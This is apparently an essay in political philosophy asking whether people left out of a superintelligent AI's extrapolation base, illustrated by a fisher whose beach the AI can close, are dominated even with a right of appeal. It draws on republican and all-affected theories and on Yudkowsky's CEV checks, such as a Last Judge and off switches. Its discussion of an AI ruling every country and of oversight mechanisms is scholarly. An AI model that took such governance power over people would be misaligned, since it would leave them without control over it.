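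Bloks and Häuser start from favourable cases, in which citizens of a stable and influential democracy live in another well-ordered country on good terms with their own, and poverty did not force them abroad. The protection of their home citizenship weakens as they put down roots, because leaving then means giving up friends and work. It also weakens if the home country is poor or the two countries fall out, and war may destroy it. Refugees and stateless people have no effective citizenship elsewhere, so Bloks and Häuser think these people need a path to full citizenship where they live. A local vote may be enough for someone whose own country can protect her.

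Other republicans think that all residents need more than a right to challenge decisions. In *Political rights, republican freedom, and temporary workers*, Sager (2012) argues that even workers who will soon go home should be able to vote while they live under a state's power, because the state can interfere with them just as arbitrarily as with settled residents. Pettit had counted all "more or less permanent residents of the state's territory" as members of a republic, so he too would give settled foreigners more than a right to challenge.

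Sager accepts that this conclusion depends on the factual claim that nothing else would protect temporary workers well enough, and so examines the alternatives. Courts can enforce existing law, but they cannot put a new problem on the political agenda, and the continuing abuse of guest workers shows how much they miss. Trade unions may gain from a labour market in which foreigners do the worst-paid work. Home countries often have little influence over the richer states that employ their people. The Philippines, which had about 8.5 million people overseas by the estimate Sager cites, tried to protect them, with mixed results. Often it could do no more than bring a worker home, and workers may prefer mistreatment abroad to unemployment in the Philippines.

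Buckinx's *Non-Domination Through Citizenship* also objects to the substitutes on principle. Even if a country's courts protect foreign residents well, only citizens control those courts, at least indirectly, through the politicians they elect and the constitution they uphold. Foreigners must hope that the courts stay as they are, so for them the judges resemble a kindly master. Buckinx makes the same objection to giving foreigners the vote without citizenship, because citizens can take that vote away again. Foreigners could once vote in parts of the United States, but the last state to allow it stopped in the 1920s, and the foreigners presumably had no say. She concludes that residents have a claim to citizenship from the time they move in, although she concedes that states may not be able to grant it to all of them.

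This objection is strong against any right that the host country grants and can withdraw. It is weaker against a second citizenship, which the host country did not grant and cannot revoke, so Bloks and Häuser can answer that their denizen does not rely only on her host's goodwill. But her home government may decide that a trade deal matters more than her complaint. The right to leave also limits only how badly the host can treat her before she goes, and gives her little control over what it does if she stays. That may be enough protection for a young engineer on a two-year contract, but a parent with a mortgage and children at the local school would have to give up much of her life to leave.

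The philosophers disagree partly because they have different denizens in mind. But even on the view most favourable to unequal rights, a power to challenge decisions is enough only for someone who has a tolerable place to go and a government willing and able to stand up for her.

### A fisher with nowhere else to go

The fisher outside the coalition clearly has affected interests, so Bauböck's first principle would give her a hearing before the AI closed her fishing ground. His second principle less clearly applies to her, because he usually limits it to people within a government's jurisdiction and she lives outside the coalition's territory. But he recognises that an army can coerce people abroad so thoroughly that it owes them equal respect and concern. An AI that can close her beach and keep her off it resembles an occupying army more than a careless neighbour. If the comparison is right,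 she can demand equal protection and a right to contest what the AI does.

Whether she can also demand membership depends on how much her own country still decides for itself. Suppose the AI deals only with matters that cross borders, such as migrating fish, and her country still makes its own laws. She then has a vote at home and a government that can speak for her abroad, much like the people in Pettit's account of international bodies. By Bauböck's reasoning, she would not need a place in the extrapolation base. He might even object to giving her one, because it would let an outsider help set another people's agenda.

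Suppose the AI decides everything important everywhere, and her parliament legislates only on what the AI leaves to it. The fisher can still vote, but the government she elects has nothing to bargain with. She can't escape the AI by leaving, since its power reaches every country. She could move to the coalition, if it admitted her, but its builders might have fixed the extrapolation base before she arrived. Her second citizenship would protect her no better than a refugee's does, and Bloks and Häuser think a refugee still needs a path to full membership.

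Honohan's argument about borders would support at least a right to contest the rule that keeps the fisher out of the base. Bauböck's principles support a stronger claim. If the fisher's autonomy and well-being now depend on how the coalition governs itself, she has a stake in membership, and Bauböck would have reason to give her authorial power in the coalition.

The coalition could instead reduce the AI's reach. Bauböck accepts one people's claim to govern itself only if other peoples can do the same, and an AI that left the fisher's country nothing important to decide would violate that condition. The remedy would then be to restore her country's independence, as it was for Algeria, and she would regain authorial power there. If the coalition gave her only a right of appeal, she would be like the subjects of Bauböck's enlightened monarch, with a government that listened to her but no share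 in governing anywhere that mattered.

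## The case that challenge without authorship leaves people dominated

The subjects of Bauböck's enlightened monarch can contest anything he does, yet few people would call them free. Pettit's critics have tried to explain what such subjects lack. Most of these critics were writing about citizens, who can vote as well as contest decisions, but their objections matter more for outsiders, who may have only the right to contest.

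### Judges or tribunes

When one person challenges a decision, someone else has to judge the challenge. Pettit gives this job largely to courts, tribunals and commissions, and he wanted them to hear complaints "away from the tumult of popular discussion". Axtmann (2019), in *Freedom and Political Form*, quotes this remark to argue that Pettit has removed the people from democracy. They may object, but professionals decide whether the objection has merit. Axtmann adds that richer and better-educated people take a larger part in politics. If the same is true of lawsuits and consultations, the people with the most to complain about will often be the least able to complain.

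Roussin (2013), in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie ?*, objects more narrowly that unelected bodies have a near monopoly on the official means of contesting a law. She does not object to protest movements or investigative journalists. Defenders of these unelected bodies justify the arrangement by promising better decisions. Earlier democrats had a larger role for citizens in mind. Pennsylvania's council of censors and the national jury proposed by the French revolutionary Hérault de Séchelles were meant to let citizens keep watch over the representatives they had elected. Roussin thinks today's bodies may work against democracy unless they come under closer democratic control.

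The political theorist John McCormick finds a better model in ancient Rome. The plebeians, Rome's common people, elected their own tribunes, and no member of the old noble families could hold the office. A tribune could veto actions by the senate or a magistrate, prosecute powerful men before the people, and put laws to the plebeian assembly, whose votes came to bind the whole city. Machiavelli wrote that the tribunes "halted the insolence of the nobles", and McCormick's *Greater, more honorable and more useful to the republic* (2010) uses Machiavelli's account of Rome as a guide to what ordinary citizens need.

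According to an article on openDemocracy, McCormick complains that Pettit guards so carefully against the tyranny of the majority that his republic ends up strongly aristocratic. McCormick fears the rich and well connected more than the majority. For the United States, he has proposed a tribunate of 51 citizens chosen by lottery from outside the political and economic elite. Each year they could veto one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, call a referendum and begin impeachments. Pettit and McCormick both want the people to be able to stop their government, but they disagree about who should have that power. Vergara, in *Republican Constitutionalism*, calls McCormick's model "tribunician" democracy and contrasts it with Pettit's "contestatory" kind.

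Tribunes can let people down too. In 133 BC the tribune Marcus Octavius vetoed a land reform that would have helped poor Romans, and his colleague Tiberius Gracchus got the assembly to depose him. Fifty-one ordinary citizens might also care very little about an unpopular minority, which could do better before a judge. The case for courts does not have to assume that judges are wiser than voters. In *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*, Hickey complains that sceptics too readily attribute this assumption to their opponents, and he uses republican thought to ask whether judicial review makes a state's authority more legitimate. A republican could say that it does, because someone who lost the vote can go to court, where the winners must answer her.

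Richard Bellamy, another republican, would find this inadequate. In *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) he points out that people disagree about rights as sincerely as they do about taxes. Judges disagree too, and a divided court decides by voting, so the opinions of a few judges count for more than those of millions of citizens. Bellamy thinks the real protection is an equal vote in a system of competing parties. A party must assemble a majority from many groups to govern, which gives it a reason to listen to people who voted against it last time. Urbinati's *Competing for Liberty* (2012) traces the dispute to its origins and treats the republican idea of freedom as a critique of democracy. She prefers the democratic tradition, in which people are free because they have equal power to make the laws.

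One objection is that a minority could vote for a century and never win. Bellamy answers that few groups lose on every question, because most people belong to several groups and parties need allies. This answer is reasonable for voters who are in the minority on farm subsidies but not on schools. It is much less reassuring for a small group that nearly everyone dislikes.

Suppose the coalition gives the fisher an appeal and appoints every judge who will hear it. She can now stop the AI from closing her fishing ground if the judges agree with her. But she depends on their goodwill, or the coalition's, even if they rule for her every time. She is therefore still dominated, as the objection claims, though perhaps less than before. Fairer judges would not cure this. Giving outsiders a share in choosing the judges would help, and a tribunate would help more. The two billion people outside the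 coalition might fill it by lot, and it could halt the AI's projects, bring charges against the coalition's officials and put binding rules to a vote of outsiders. But that last power is a form of authorship. The tribunes protected the plebeians partly because they could make law, so McCormick's model gives little support to the idea that challenge is enough on its own.

If the six billion adopted Bellamy's remedy, abolishing the tribunal and relying on their own equal votes, they would free themselves from unelected judges. But the fisher would lose her only protection, because equal votes protect only the people who have them. His argument therefore supports giving her a vote, or leaving her own parliament something important to decide. Until one of these happens, she has good reason to want the judges.

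Pettit also answers the complaint that experts decide in the people's place. He thinks that if a state appoints experts under tight constraints, they will probably make the decisions people would make themselves if they had all the relevant information. Axtmann asks why anyone should have to accept another person's reasoning as her own. The coalition's AI would be an extreme version of Pettit's idea, since it acts on what six billion people would want if they knew more. But even if it predicted their wishes perfectly, it would not show what the fisher would decide, because she is not one of those people.

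### The power to raise a question

In *Democracy across Borders* (2007), the philosopher James Bohman argues that people escape domination only if they have a "democratic minimum", which includes the power to initiate deliberation. Someone with this power can raise questions with the people she shares institutions with, including how those institutions should work. Bohman thinks contestation comes too late, because someone who can only contest has to wait for others to act and then argue on their terms.

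Bohman calls the power a minimum because people can use it to get more. A resident who can raise the question of who should vote may one day win the vote, while one who can only appeal against parking fines has no regular way to ask for powers beyond those others chose to give her. The idea draws heavily on Hannah Arendt, whom Axtmann quotes describing freedom as the freedom "to depart and begin something new and unheard-of".

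One reply is that challenges often start something new. Roussin observes that even well-meaning governments overlook facts and interests that contestation can bring to light. A lawsuit over one prison can begin a national argument about where prisons should go. Another is that raising a question may achieve very little. A million EU citizens can ask the European Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must answer them, but it does not have to propose anything. If the power to initiate deliberation is only a right to an answer, it could leave people nearly as dependent as before.

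Both replies have some force, but Bohman's objection still holds in one important kind of case. The fisher can appeal when the AI decides to close her fishing ground, but if the fish are disappearing and the AI has not taken up the problem, she has no decision to appeal. This looks like a false negative, a good policy that nobody adopted, and it is not domination in Pettit's sense, because failing to help someone is different from having the power to interfere with her.

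But the fisher may also want to ask why the extrapolation base contains six billion people rather than eight, or why her tribunal has three judges, all from the coalition. The builders settled these things before she had any rights, so there may be no new decision for her to contest. Here the missing power does concern domination, because she cannot challenge the arrangements that expose her to interference. An appeal would come closer to Bohman's minimum if she could challenge the rules of the appeal itself before the tribunal and the coalition then had to reconsider them.

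### Influence and control

Pettit later proposed a stricter test. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that a state's coercion does not dominate people if they share equally in controlling those in power. Control is more than influence. Someone waving his arms in a busy junction influences the traffic but only causes chaos, while a police officer waving her arms gives it a direction.

According to the book's chapter *Democratic control*, people control their state only if they push it in a direction acceptable to them, or at least to those willing to live with others as equals. Their influence must also meet three conditions.

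- It must be *individualized*. Each person has to share in it equally, so it is not enough for the people as a body to be powerful. A permanent minority that belongs to a powerful people might have almost no influence of its own.
- It must be *unconditioned*. It cannot depend on the goodwill of the government or of anyone else. An assembly that can pass laws only while the army tolerates it has influence on the army's conditions.
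- It must be *efficacious*. It has to shape what the government does, and do so enough that people who lose can reasonably put the result down to bad luck.

An episode from British politics shows how contestation can fall short of this. *What Kind of Democracy Should We Want?* (White, 2014) describes the Welfare Reform Bill's passage through the House of Lords, the unelected chamber that revises legislation, in January 2012. A network of sick and disabled people had campaigned effectively against parts of the bill, and the Lords passed several significant amendments. The government then claimed "financial privilege", a doctrine that lets the elected House of Commons overrule the Lords on money, and forced the bill through. The campaigners had persuaded the right forum, but the government did not have to answer their arguments. White says the Lords turned out not to be a point of contestatory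 power at all.

Pettit judges whether people have enough control by the tough-luck test, which his 2026 draft makes more precise. A decision can pass even if some officials were hostile to the losers, provided the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without the hostility. The losers may be wrong about whether a decision passes, and they can keep trying to reverse one that does.

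Axtmann thinks the language of luck conceals inequalities of power. When the same people lose repeatedly because they have less money and influence, calling it misfortune makes it seem that nobody caused it. This is a fair objection to the wording, but it is less damaging to the test itself, because Pettit applies the test to a system of control that people share with enough equality. A country where the rich regularly get their way would fail. This leaves open whether any country passes, and Pettit says he is not trying to settle what is feasible.

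Pettit still supports contestation, but as part of a more demanding view. The 2012 book calls for it, and the 2026 draft pairs it with selection. Pettit describes the tough-luck test as one of the ideas he introduced or clarified after *Republicanism* appeared in 1997. The system as a whole has to pass that test, and nothing in the theory suggests that contestation would pass it alone.

There is a further reason to doubt that the power to contest decisions is enough on its own. Pettit says that someone who contests a decision acts in the people's name, as long as others accept her claim to do so under the constitution, and that her success depends on "judicial or electoral resolution". An outsider cannot count on either. She does not belong to the people in whose name citizens go to court, and if the judges reject her case, she cannot take it to the voters as one of them.

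In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit asks how a state can justify its power over its "more or less permanently resident members", so his theory does not strictly cover the fisher, who lives outside the coalition. But he favours control because only control prevents the state's will from dominating the individual, and that reason applies to anyone whom a power can coerce. It therefore seems fair to ask how she would do under his conditions.

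Suppose she can appeal to a quick, independent tribunal that the AI obeys. Her influence may then be quite efficacious, since she can keep her fishing ground open. It is still not equal to that of the six billion, because their extrapolated wishes direct everything the AI does, while she can only object to the results. Her influence is also conditional if the coalition can take the appeal away. The builders could make her much more secure by designing the AI so that nobody, including themselves, could remove her right to appeal. But that would conflict with CEV as Yudkowsky described it, which lets the extrapolated wishes rewrite the procedure.

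A critic of republicanism might say that citizens are in the same position. Niko Kolodny argues that if the people can restrain the state, they can also stop restraining it and let it act against anyone they dislike. Pettit replies by comparing the people to drivers. Drivers together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they cannot decide as a group to abandon those rules because they have no shared plan for doing so. This reply may work for a large public that can act together only in certain ways, but it would not help the fisher, because a coalition with its own government could repeal her right of appeal by an ordinary vote.

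Pettit also distinguishes several powers a state could use to dominate people, and a right of appeal deals with some of them better than others. One is *corralling* power, which lets a state force people to live under it. He partly excuses ordinary states for this, because everyone now has to live under some state and no particular state is to blame. An invading state has no such excuse, and neither would an AI that extended its power to the fisher's beach. Even if she could appeal against particular decisions, she still couldn't escape the AI's power.

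*Discriminatory* power lets a state treat like cases differently. An appeal helps most against this kind of power. If the AI closes the fisher's ground but leaves a similar one open to the coalition's boats, she can ask the tribunal to compare the two.

*Discretionary* power lets a state choose whatever general laws it likes. The AI might close every inshore fishery in the world under the same rule, and the tribunal might find that the AI had treated everyone alike. The fisher's complaint would then be about the rule itself. She has no remedy if the tribunal can review only whether the AI followed its own rules. A tribunal that can also review whether the rule gives her interests proper weight can help her much more, but she will depend on its view of what that weight is.

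The tough-luck test gives a similar result. It covers what Pettit calls an "ill or indifferent will", and an AI that follows the wishes of six billion people is indifferent to the fisher by design, even if it isn't hostile to her. Her interests count only so far as other people happen to care about them. When the AI builds a port on her beach, she can't put that down to luck, since the system was working properly when it left her wishes out. The argument from control therefore shows, more clearly than the others, that she would still be dominated if she had a right of appeal. But by republican standards the appeal would make her less dominated, and much less if the tribunal could overturn general rules and nobody could abolish it.

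### Decisions made in someone's name

Every objection so far has been that challengers remain dominated. In *Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion*, Gray argues that leaving people out of a decision can wrong them in another way, and that the two wrongs need different remedies.

Gray starts with domination. Suppose the United States passes a law that allows factories to pump heavy pollution into Canada. Canadians seem to have a good claim to take part in the decision, since their health is at stake. Now suppose the government repeals the law before it harms any Canadian. If people had a claim only when a decision affected them, the Canadians' claim would have weakened or disappeared. But the United States could still pass the law again whenever it liked. Gray concludes that Canadians should object to its power to do this to them. He criticizes the all-affected and all-subjected principles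 on the same grounds, because both base people's claims on what a decision does to them and leave out the relationship that exposed them to it.

The remedy Gray proposes for this complaint varies with how far someone relies on another's will, how unequal their power is, and how much room there is for arbitrary decisions. People must have enough rights and standing to be secure, but this need not include an equal vote. Canadians might be secure with a treaty and a court that could stop the pollution, without electing members of Congress. Gray agrees that outsiders can be dominated by decisions nobody has yet made, but his answer partly supports those who favour editorial power, because he thinks a strong enough right to challenge could sometimes end domination.

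The other complaint is *usurpation*, a term Gray takes from the political theorist Patchen Markell. In *The Insufficiency of Non-Domination* (2008), Markell argued that we should ask about people's involvement in what happens as well as their control over it: "to what extent is it happening through you, through your activity?" For Gray, usurpation occurs when someone else's judgement displaces yours on a matter that is yours to decide, alone or equally with others.

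Gray illustrates this with a benevolent technocrat who follows the established rules perfectly and always serves her constituents' interests. They have no complaint about arbitrary power, and would probably defer to her judgement if she asked them, but she never asks. Gray thinks she wrongs them by deciding in their name without giving them the chance to decide. He finds the same fault in a town council that quietly approves a development without public participation, and in the International Monetary Fund when it takes over managing a country's budget.

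Gray thinks people have an unqualified right to an equal say when an institution makes collective decisions on their behalf and involves them in carrying those decisions out, and that the case is stronger still if they cannot realistically leave. A right to challenge decisions would not give them an equal say even if they won every challenge, because others would still have made the decisions.

Republicans may doubt that the technocrat shows a separate wrong, because to them she looks like the kindly master again. If she could stop following the rules whenever she liked, her constituents are dominated. If somebody prevents her from breaking them, it matters who that is, because constituents who enforce the rules themselves are not excluded from politics. A cleaner example would be a people who can reliably stop their government but never take part in its decisions. Pettit comes close to this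 when he says, as Axtmann quotes him, that a self-ruling people may often "run on automatic pilot". In his view, they rule themselves because they can contest decisions at will and force the government to amend them. But his citizens can also vote. A people who could only stop the government would have a good deal of control and no involvement. That does seem to be a distinct loss, although one could accept this and still think domination much worse.

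Whether the AI usurps the fisher's judgement depends on what it requires of her. If it puts a barrier across her beach, it interferes with her without involving her in a common project. If it assigns her a quota, makes her report her catches and tells the world that it is carrying out the will of humanity, it does involve her in one, and it claims to speak for her. Gray recalls the French political writer Benjamin Constant's distinction between a despot, who lets people keep silent, and a usurper, who forces them to speak. Under a despot, the fisher could complain only of domination, and an excellent tribunal might go some way to meet that complaint. Under a usurper, she could also make Gray's other complaint, that her judgement is usurped, which no tribunal would meet.

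Kolodny offers her another complaint that does not depend on domination. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), as Pettit reports, he argues that people have a claim not to stand below others in a social hierarchy, and that rulers can avoid placing anyone below them partly by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions. Suppose a citizen of the coalition owns a holiday house on the fisher's beach. The AI considers his wishes about the beach but not hers, and she may reasonably resent that even if the AI leaves her alone. But Kolodny thinks that a person can be inferior only to another person, and only if the two have a genuine relationship. The complaint therefore makes sense between neighbours, but it is harder to see how she could have it against six billion strangers.

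Giving the fisher a place in the extrapolation base would not resolve the usurpation complaint. The AI would take account of her wishes, so she would be less at the mercy of other people's. But it would still work out what she would want without asking her, just as the technocrat acts on judgements that her constituents would probably have accepted. The six billion people already in the base are in the same position. The AI acts in their name more plainly than in hers, and they do not decide anything either. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over eventually. Until then, a larger base would give more people influence over the AI, but if Gray is right, it would also give more people grounds to complain that the AI had taken their decisions from them.

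## Including everyone affected, or trusting those who are included

The fisher would have no need to challenge the AI if it already counted her wishes with everyone else's, or if she could trust the people whose wishes it did count. Some philosophers of democracy argue that ordinary politics should include everyone affected. In his design for CEV, Yudkowsky would combine inclusion with trust by counting the wishes of every living human and trusting them to care for whatever else matters, including animals and people not yet born.

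### Votes for nearly everyone

A people cannot decide by vote who belongs to it, because somebody must first decide who may take part in that vote. Most states rely on territory or nationality. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argues that these matter only because neighbours and compatriots usually affect one another's interests, so everyone whose interests are affected should have a vote. He prefers this test to asking whom a law binds. For example, a country's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but also affects foreign fishermen.

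It is hard to say who a decision affects before it has been made. Suppose a council must choose whether to build a port on a beach. If "affected" means affected by what the council actually does, the people who fish from the beach have a claim to vote only if the port goes ahead, and nobody can draw up the electoral roll until the vote is over. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom the decision might affect. But somebody also has to decide whether the council considers a port, a nature reserve or neither, and people may have a stake in options it never considers. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore extends the vote to those who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". This gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly every decision, and its natural outcome is a single global democracy.

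Goodin thinks it does no harm to include people who have no stake in a decision. If they vote purely on their interests, they will vote at random and make no difference to the result. He admits that this fails if their votes are not random, and prejudice or rumour could easily sway them. The argument can fail even if their votes are random. If eight billion people voted by tossing coins, the gap between yes and no would typically be tens of thousands of votes (the standard deviation is the square root of eight billion, or about 89,000). A village of 500 people who all voted the same way would then win only about 50.2 per cent of the time.

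*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but objects that this reading defeats the principle's purpose, which was to draw boundaries between electorates. It adds that if people get votes because their interests are at stake, it is not obvious why those votes should be equal.

Goodin concedes that a world electorate may be politically impossible, and even undesirable while people have so little sympathy for strangers. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he suggests that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide authority. According to a summary of his 2007 article, he proposes compensation under a globally agreed body of law as a fallback.

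Compensation would replace the fisher's lost income, but an AI that could take anything from her at a fixed price would still have power over her. If she could refuse the money and keep her fishing ground, she would have a veto, and if she could only dispute the amount, she would need a tribunal. Either way, falling back on compensation would bring back the right of challenge that full inclusion was supposed to make unnecessary.

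### A say in proportion to the stakes

Gustaf Arrhenius defends the all-affected principle without concluding that everyone must vote on everything. He set out his position in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004) and developed it in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. He treats the principle as an ideal for judging institutions, so it does not matter that no state could assemble a new electorate for each decision. Under this ideal, people should influence a decision in proportion to their stake in it.

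One of his examples is Barsebäck, a nuclear power station on the Swedish coast opposite Copenhagen. Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament. Danes had hardly any democratic influence over it, although they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

Influence can take many forms, including a vote, a veto, a right to make proposals or just a right to join the discussion. Arrhenius uses this flexibility to answer Robert Nozick, who imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her choice greatly affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should put it to a vote. Arrhenius agrees and would give her a veto because she has a strong interest in choosing her own husband. The suitors may still try to influence her by sending flowers and pleading their case. On this theory, a right of challenge needs no separate justification because it is one way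 of including people.

Arrhenius measures a person's stake by comparing the possible outcomes. Suppose one policy gives group X a benefit of 10 and makes group Y worse off by 10, while the alternative gives X a benefit of 5 and leaves Y as it was. X has 5 units at stake and Y has 10, so Y should have more influence. Because these stakes are the same whichever policy wins, the measure avoids the circularity that troubled Goodin. On this measure, most people will have little or nothing at stake in most choices.

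However, the measure depends heavily on who draws up the options. If the AI considers only a port and a marine reserve, the fisher loses her fishing ground either way, so she has little at stake in the choice between them and little claim to influence it. She needs a third option, in which the AI leaves her ground alone. Goodin's principle would support her demand for one because it covers every possible agenda, but it would also give nearly everyone else in the world a say.

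Goodin and Arrhenius have since worked together on the rival idea that people should have a say in the laws that bind them. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), they suggest treating this idea as part of the all-affected principle, since being subject to a law is one way of being affected.

### Self-government without harm

Ben Saunders holds instead that any group may govern itself as long as it does not harm outsiders. Outsiders' interests limit what the group may do, but they do not entitle outsiders to a vote. This seems right for a chess club. It also rules out what Americans do in another case that Arrhenius imagines, where they vote to hold a nuclear test whose fallout the wind will carry into Mexico. Barsebäck is a harder case because it exposed Danes to the risk of a disaster that never happened.

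Republicans would have a deeper worry, which is that the harm condition still allows domination. A kindly master does his slave little or no harm but still dominates him. Somebody also has to judge whether the group has kept to the condition. If the six billion decide for themselves what counts as harming the fisher, she depends on their judgement, but if she can take the question to an independent body, she has a right of challenge. It is also a stretch to say that the six billion are governing only themselves when their AI can rearrange every coast in the world.

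In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini doubts that any single principle can settle who should have a say. When a university appoints a lecturer, the candidates are among the people most affected, but it would be absurd to let them vote. Valentini thinks affected interests bear mainly on how decisions should be made, because decision-makers should usually take those interests into account. Who should decide depends on the values at stake in the particular activity and on what is feasible.

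Valentini tests this against her own experience. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she could not vote in the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her, since she could leave Britain, and later did, but could not escape the effects of Donald Trump's presidency. Yet she felt more aggrieved about the referendum, because Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, while a worldwide American election would be unworkable. Britain also seemed to her to be changing the terms on which those residents had come, although she accepts that this is arguable because every member state had a right to leave the EU.

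Both reasons would favour the fisher. An AI that can extrapolate the wishes of six billion people can presumably manage eight billion, without the difficulties of a world election. The coalition has also changed her terms without asking her, because until then her own country decided what happened on her beach.

### Beyond humanity

A superintelligent AI would also decide the fate of animals, and perhaps of digital minds (computer programs that can feel). If having interests at stake gives someone a claim to be included, it is hard to see why only humans should have that claim.

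If an extrapolation base contained only men, or only the head of the company that built the AI, everyone else might do well, but only as far as the insiders cared about them. Few people would accept the insiders' concern as a reason for leaving everyone else out. Animals are in this position under CEV. Their prospects also look worse than those of excluded humans, because people tend to care less about creatures unlike themselves. For example, people tolerate a great deal of suffering on factory farms in exchange for cheap meat.

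The suffering could become far greater if a civilisation with a superintelligent AI spread wildlife to other planets or ran immense numbers of digital minds, without knowing or caring whether they suffered. If the base included every sentient being, the victims' own wish to escape suffering would count directly. New beings could join as they came into existence, but the AI should not count them in advance, because it could then justify almost any plan by creating huge numbers of minds that were very easy to please.

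One worry is that animals' extrapolated wishes might be bizarre or violent. A fox that knew more and thought faster might still want to hunt. Supporters of a wider base can reply that the fox's prey would be included too, and would want to avoid being hunted at least as strongly as the fox wants to hunt. But nobody knows what extrapolating a fox would involve, so both sides are guessing. Even people who accept the moral case have practical reasons to hesitate. Builders who narrowly missed this target might create many digital minds and misjudge what hurt them. A political backlash could also leave animals worse off than a human-only base would.

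### Why Yudkowsky stops at living humans

Yudkowsky thinks that including only humans can already give animals whatever they are owed. On Arbital, he argues that if people would want to protect animals after learning more and thinking longer, their extrapolated wishes will include that protection. Including animals from the start might lock in a mistake, because people might have decided against it after more thought. He also fears that animals might outvote humans and make themselves "God-Emperors" who ruled over other, suffering animals.

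He recognises that these arguments prove too much. The project's contributors could use them to justify extrapolating only their own wishes, on the grounds that those wishes would take care of the rest of humanity and that strangers' wishes might contain horrors too.

Yudkowsky therefore relies heavily on a political argument. People who are left out can get angry or withdraw their support, but animals can do neither, and they do not fund the project. The dead cannot object either. Yudkowsky says the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", and the living can include him later if they think it fair. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary that rivals might agree on without fighting over the AI.

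Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2004, when he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He would want them to consult the whole world, and they would want the same of him, since neither side could persuade the other to consult only its own people. This gives rival builders a good reason to choose a wide base of people to consult. It helps the fisher less, who will never be in a position to build an AI.

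The political argument may not support equal shares. An unsigned comment on the Arbital page points out that equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of many researchers, investors and regulators. If the aim is to stop people from abandoning the project, it might make more sense to give each person enough influence to keep them from leaving, which would mean giving more to powerful people.

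Yudkowsky needs other reasons for including young children and tribes who have never heard of AI, since they cannot support or oppose anything. He thinks it would make someone a "jerk" to ignore living people because they are powerless. They will also live in the future the AI shapes, and leaving them out might offend their relatives and would complicate a simple boundary.

These reasons cover the fisher, so a coalition that left her out would depart from CEV as Yudkowsky designed it. But several of them also apply to animals. A young dog will live in that future too, and its owner might take offence on its behalf. Of these reasons, only the simplicity of the boundary clearly supports including the child but not the dog.

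### The kindly master again

Trusting the insiders is more reasonable here than it would be under a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky expects that few people with a superintelligence serving them would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. A few insiders who cared strongly about the fisher might protect her in the same way. But Thomas Cederborg has warned that some methods of weighing wishes would also empower people who want to do harm.

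Republicans would reply that the insiders are again in the position of the kindly master. The fisher lives well because other people would wish it, and if they would not, she cannot make them reconsider. Yudkowsky gives an assurance that the insiders will admit her if that is right, but the insiders, or the people they would become, decide what is right.

There is some historical reason to doubt that the people included will look after those left out. In a chapter in Fung and Gray, Goodin describes how, before Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* hoped that the people about to gain the vote would help others to win it. Instead, middle-class voters wanted to conserve institutions they had previously attacked. Each new voter dilutes the power of existing voters, as each new member of an extrapolation base would dilute the power of existing members. CEV is meant to capture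 what people would want if they were better, so extrapolated people might be more generous than those voters, but the fisher would have to trust that they would be.

The objection is weaker for animals. A dog could not use a right of appeal, so it has to depend on somebody. Goodin would appoint guardians for people who cannot vote, such as future generations, and choose them for their closeness to the interests they represent. A guardian for animals could be independent of the six billion. The animals would then depend less on the insiders' goodwill, but they would depend on the guardian. The fisher can speak for herself, so she has a complaint if others insist on speaking for her.

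### A judge who can only say yes or no

In 2004 Yudkowsky discussed checking the extrapolation by appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the outcome before the AI acted on it and decide only whether the AI should proceed or stop.

Yudkowsky was wary of giving people today a veto over the future. If Americans of 1800 had seen the United States in 2000, even most opponents of slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thought any good future would contain something that horrifies people today. A Last Judge would therefore have to be unusually tolerant but still able to recognise a real disaster. He was not sure that CEV would need a Last Judge, and he expected that setting one up safely would be difficult.

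The programmers could also refuse to continue at any point before the AI was irrevocably running, but they could not adjust the result to suit themselves. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote. But an off switch becomes a steering wheel if the programmers can keep rejecting results until they find one they like, so he suggested limiting them to about three attempts. Choosing one result from three gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, compared with 4 bits for choosing one from sixteen.

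Yudkowsky refused to build a bill of rights into the AI. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong, and that dictating them to humanity would amount to taking over the world. He expected a bill of rights to come later from the extrapolated wishes. Until then, a minority that the majority wanted to mistreat would depend on the judge to say no.

### The contributors' vote

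Yudkowsky's later design on Arbital gives the check to the people who contributed to the project. If their extrapolated wishes are against the result for everyone, the AI tries a fallback that filters out ruthless decision-making, and if they are against that too, it shuts down. Each person's wishes count in proportion to their contribution. Yudkowsky has in mind a case in which 90 per cent of humanity, however well informed, would approve of a world where they could own and hurt artificial people.

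Yudkowsky thinks people who lose influence in the fallback cannot fairly complain, because if it is acceptable to act without regard for others, the contributors may act without regard for them. He defends the shutdown by arguing that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

The design also limits the contributors. When the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, it deletes any worry about the coming vote, so nobody's wishes shift to please the contributors. When it extrapolates the contributors, it deletes any thought that they might do better under the fallback, so they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. In Pettit's terms, they keep interventional control, since they can stop a result, but lose inhibitory control, since nobody can change course in anticipation of their objections. Pettit values inhibitory control when ordinary people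 have it over a government, but here it would let a small group of insiders shape everyone else's future without casting a vote.

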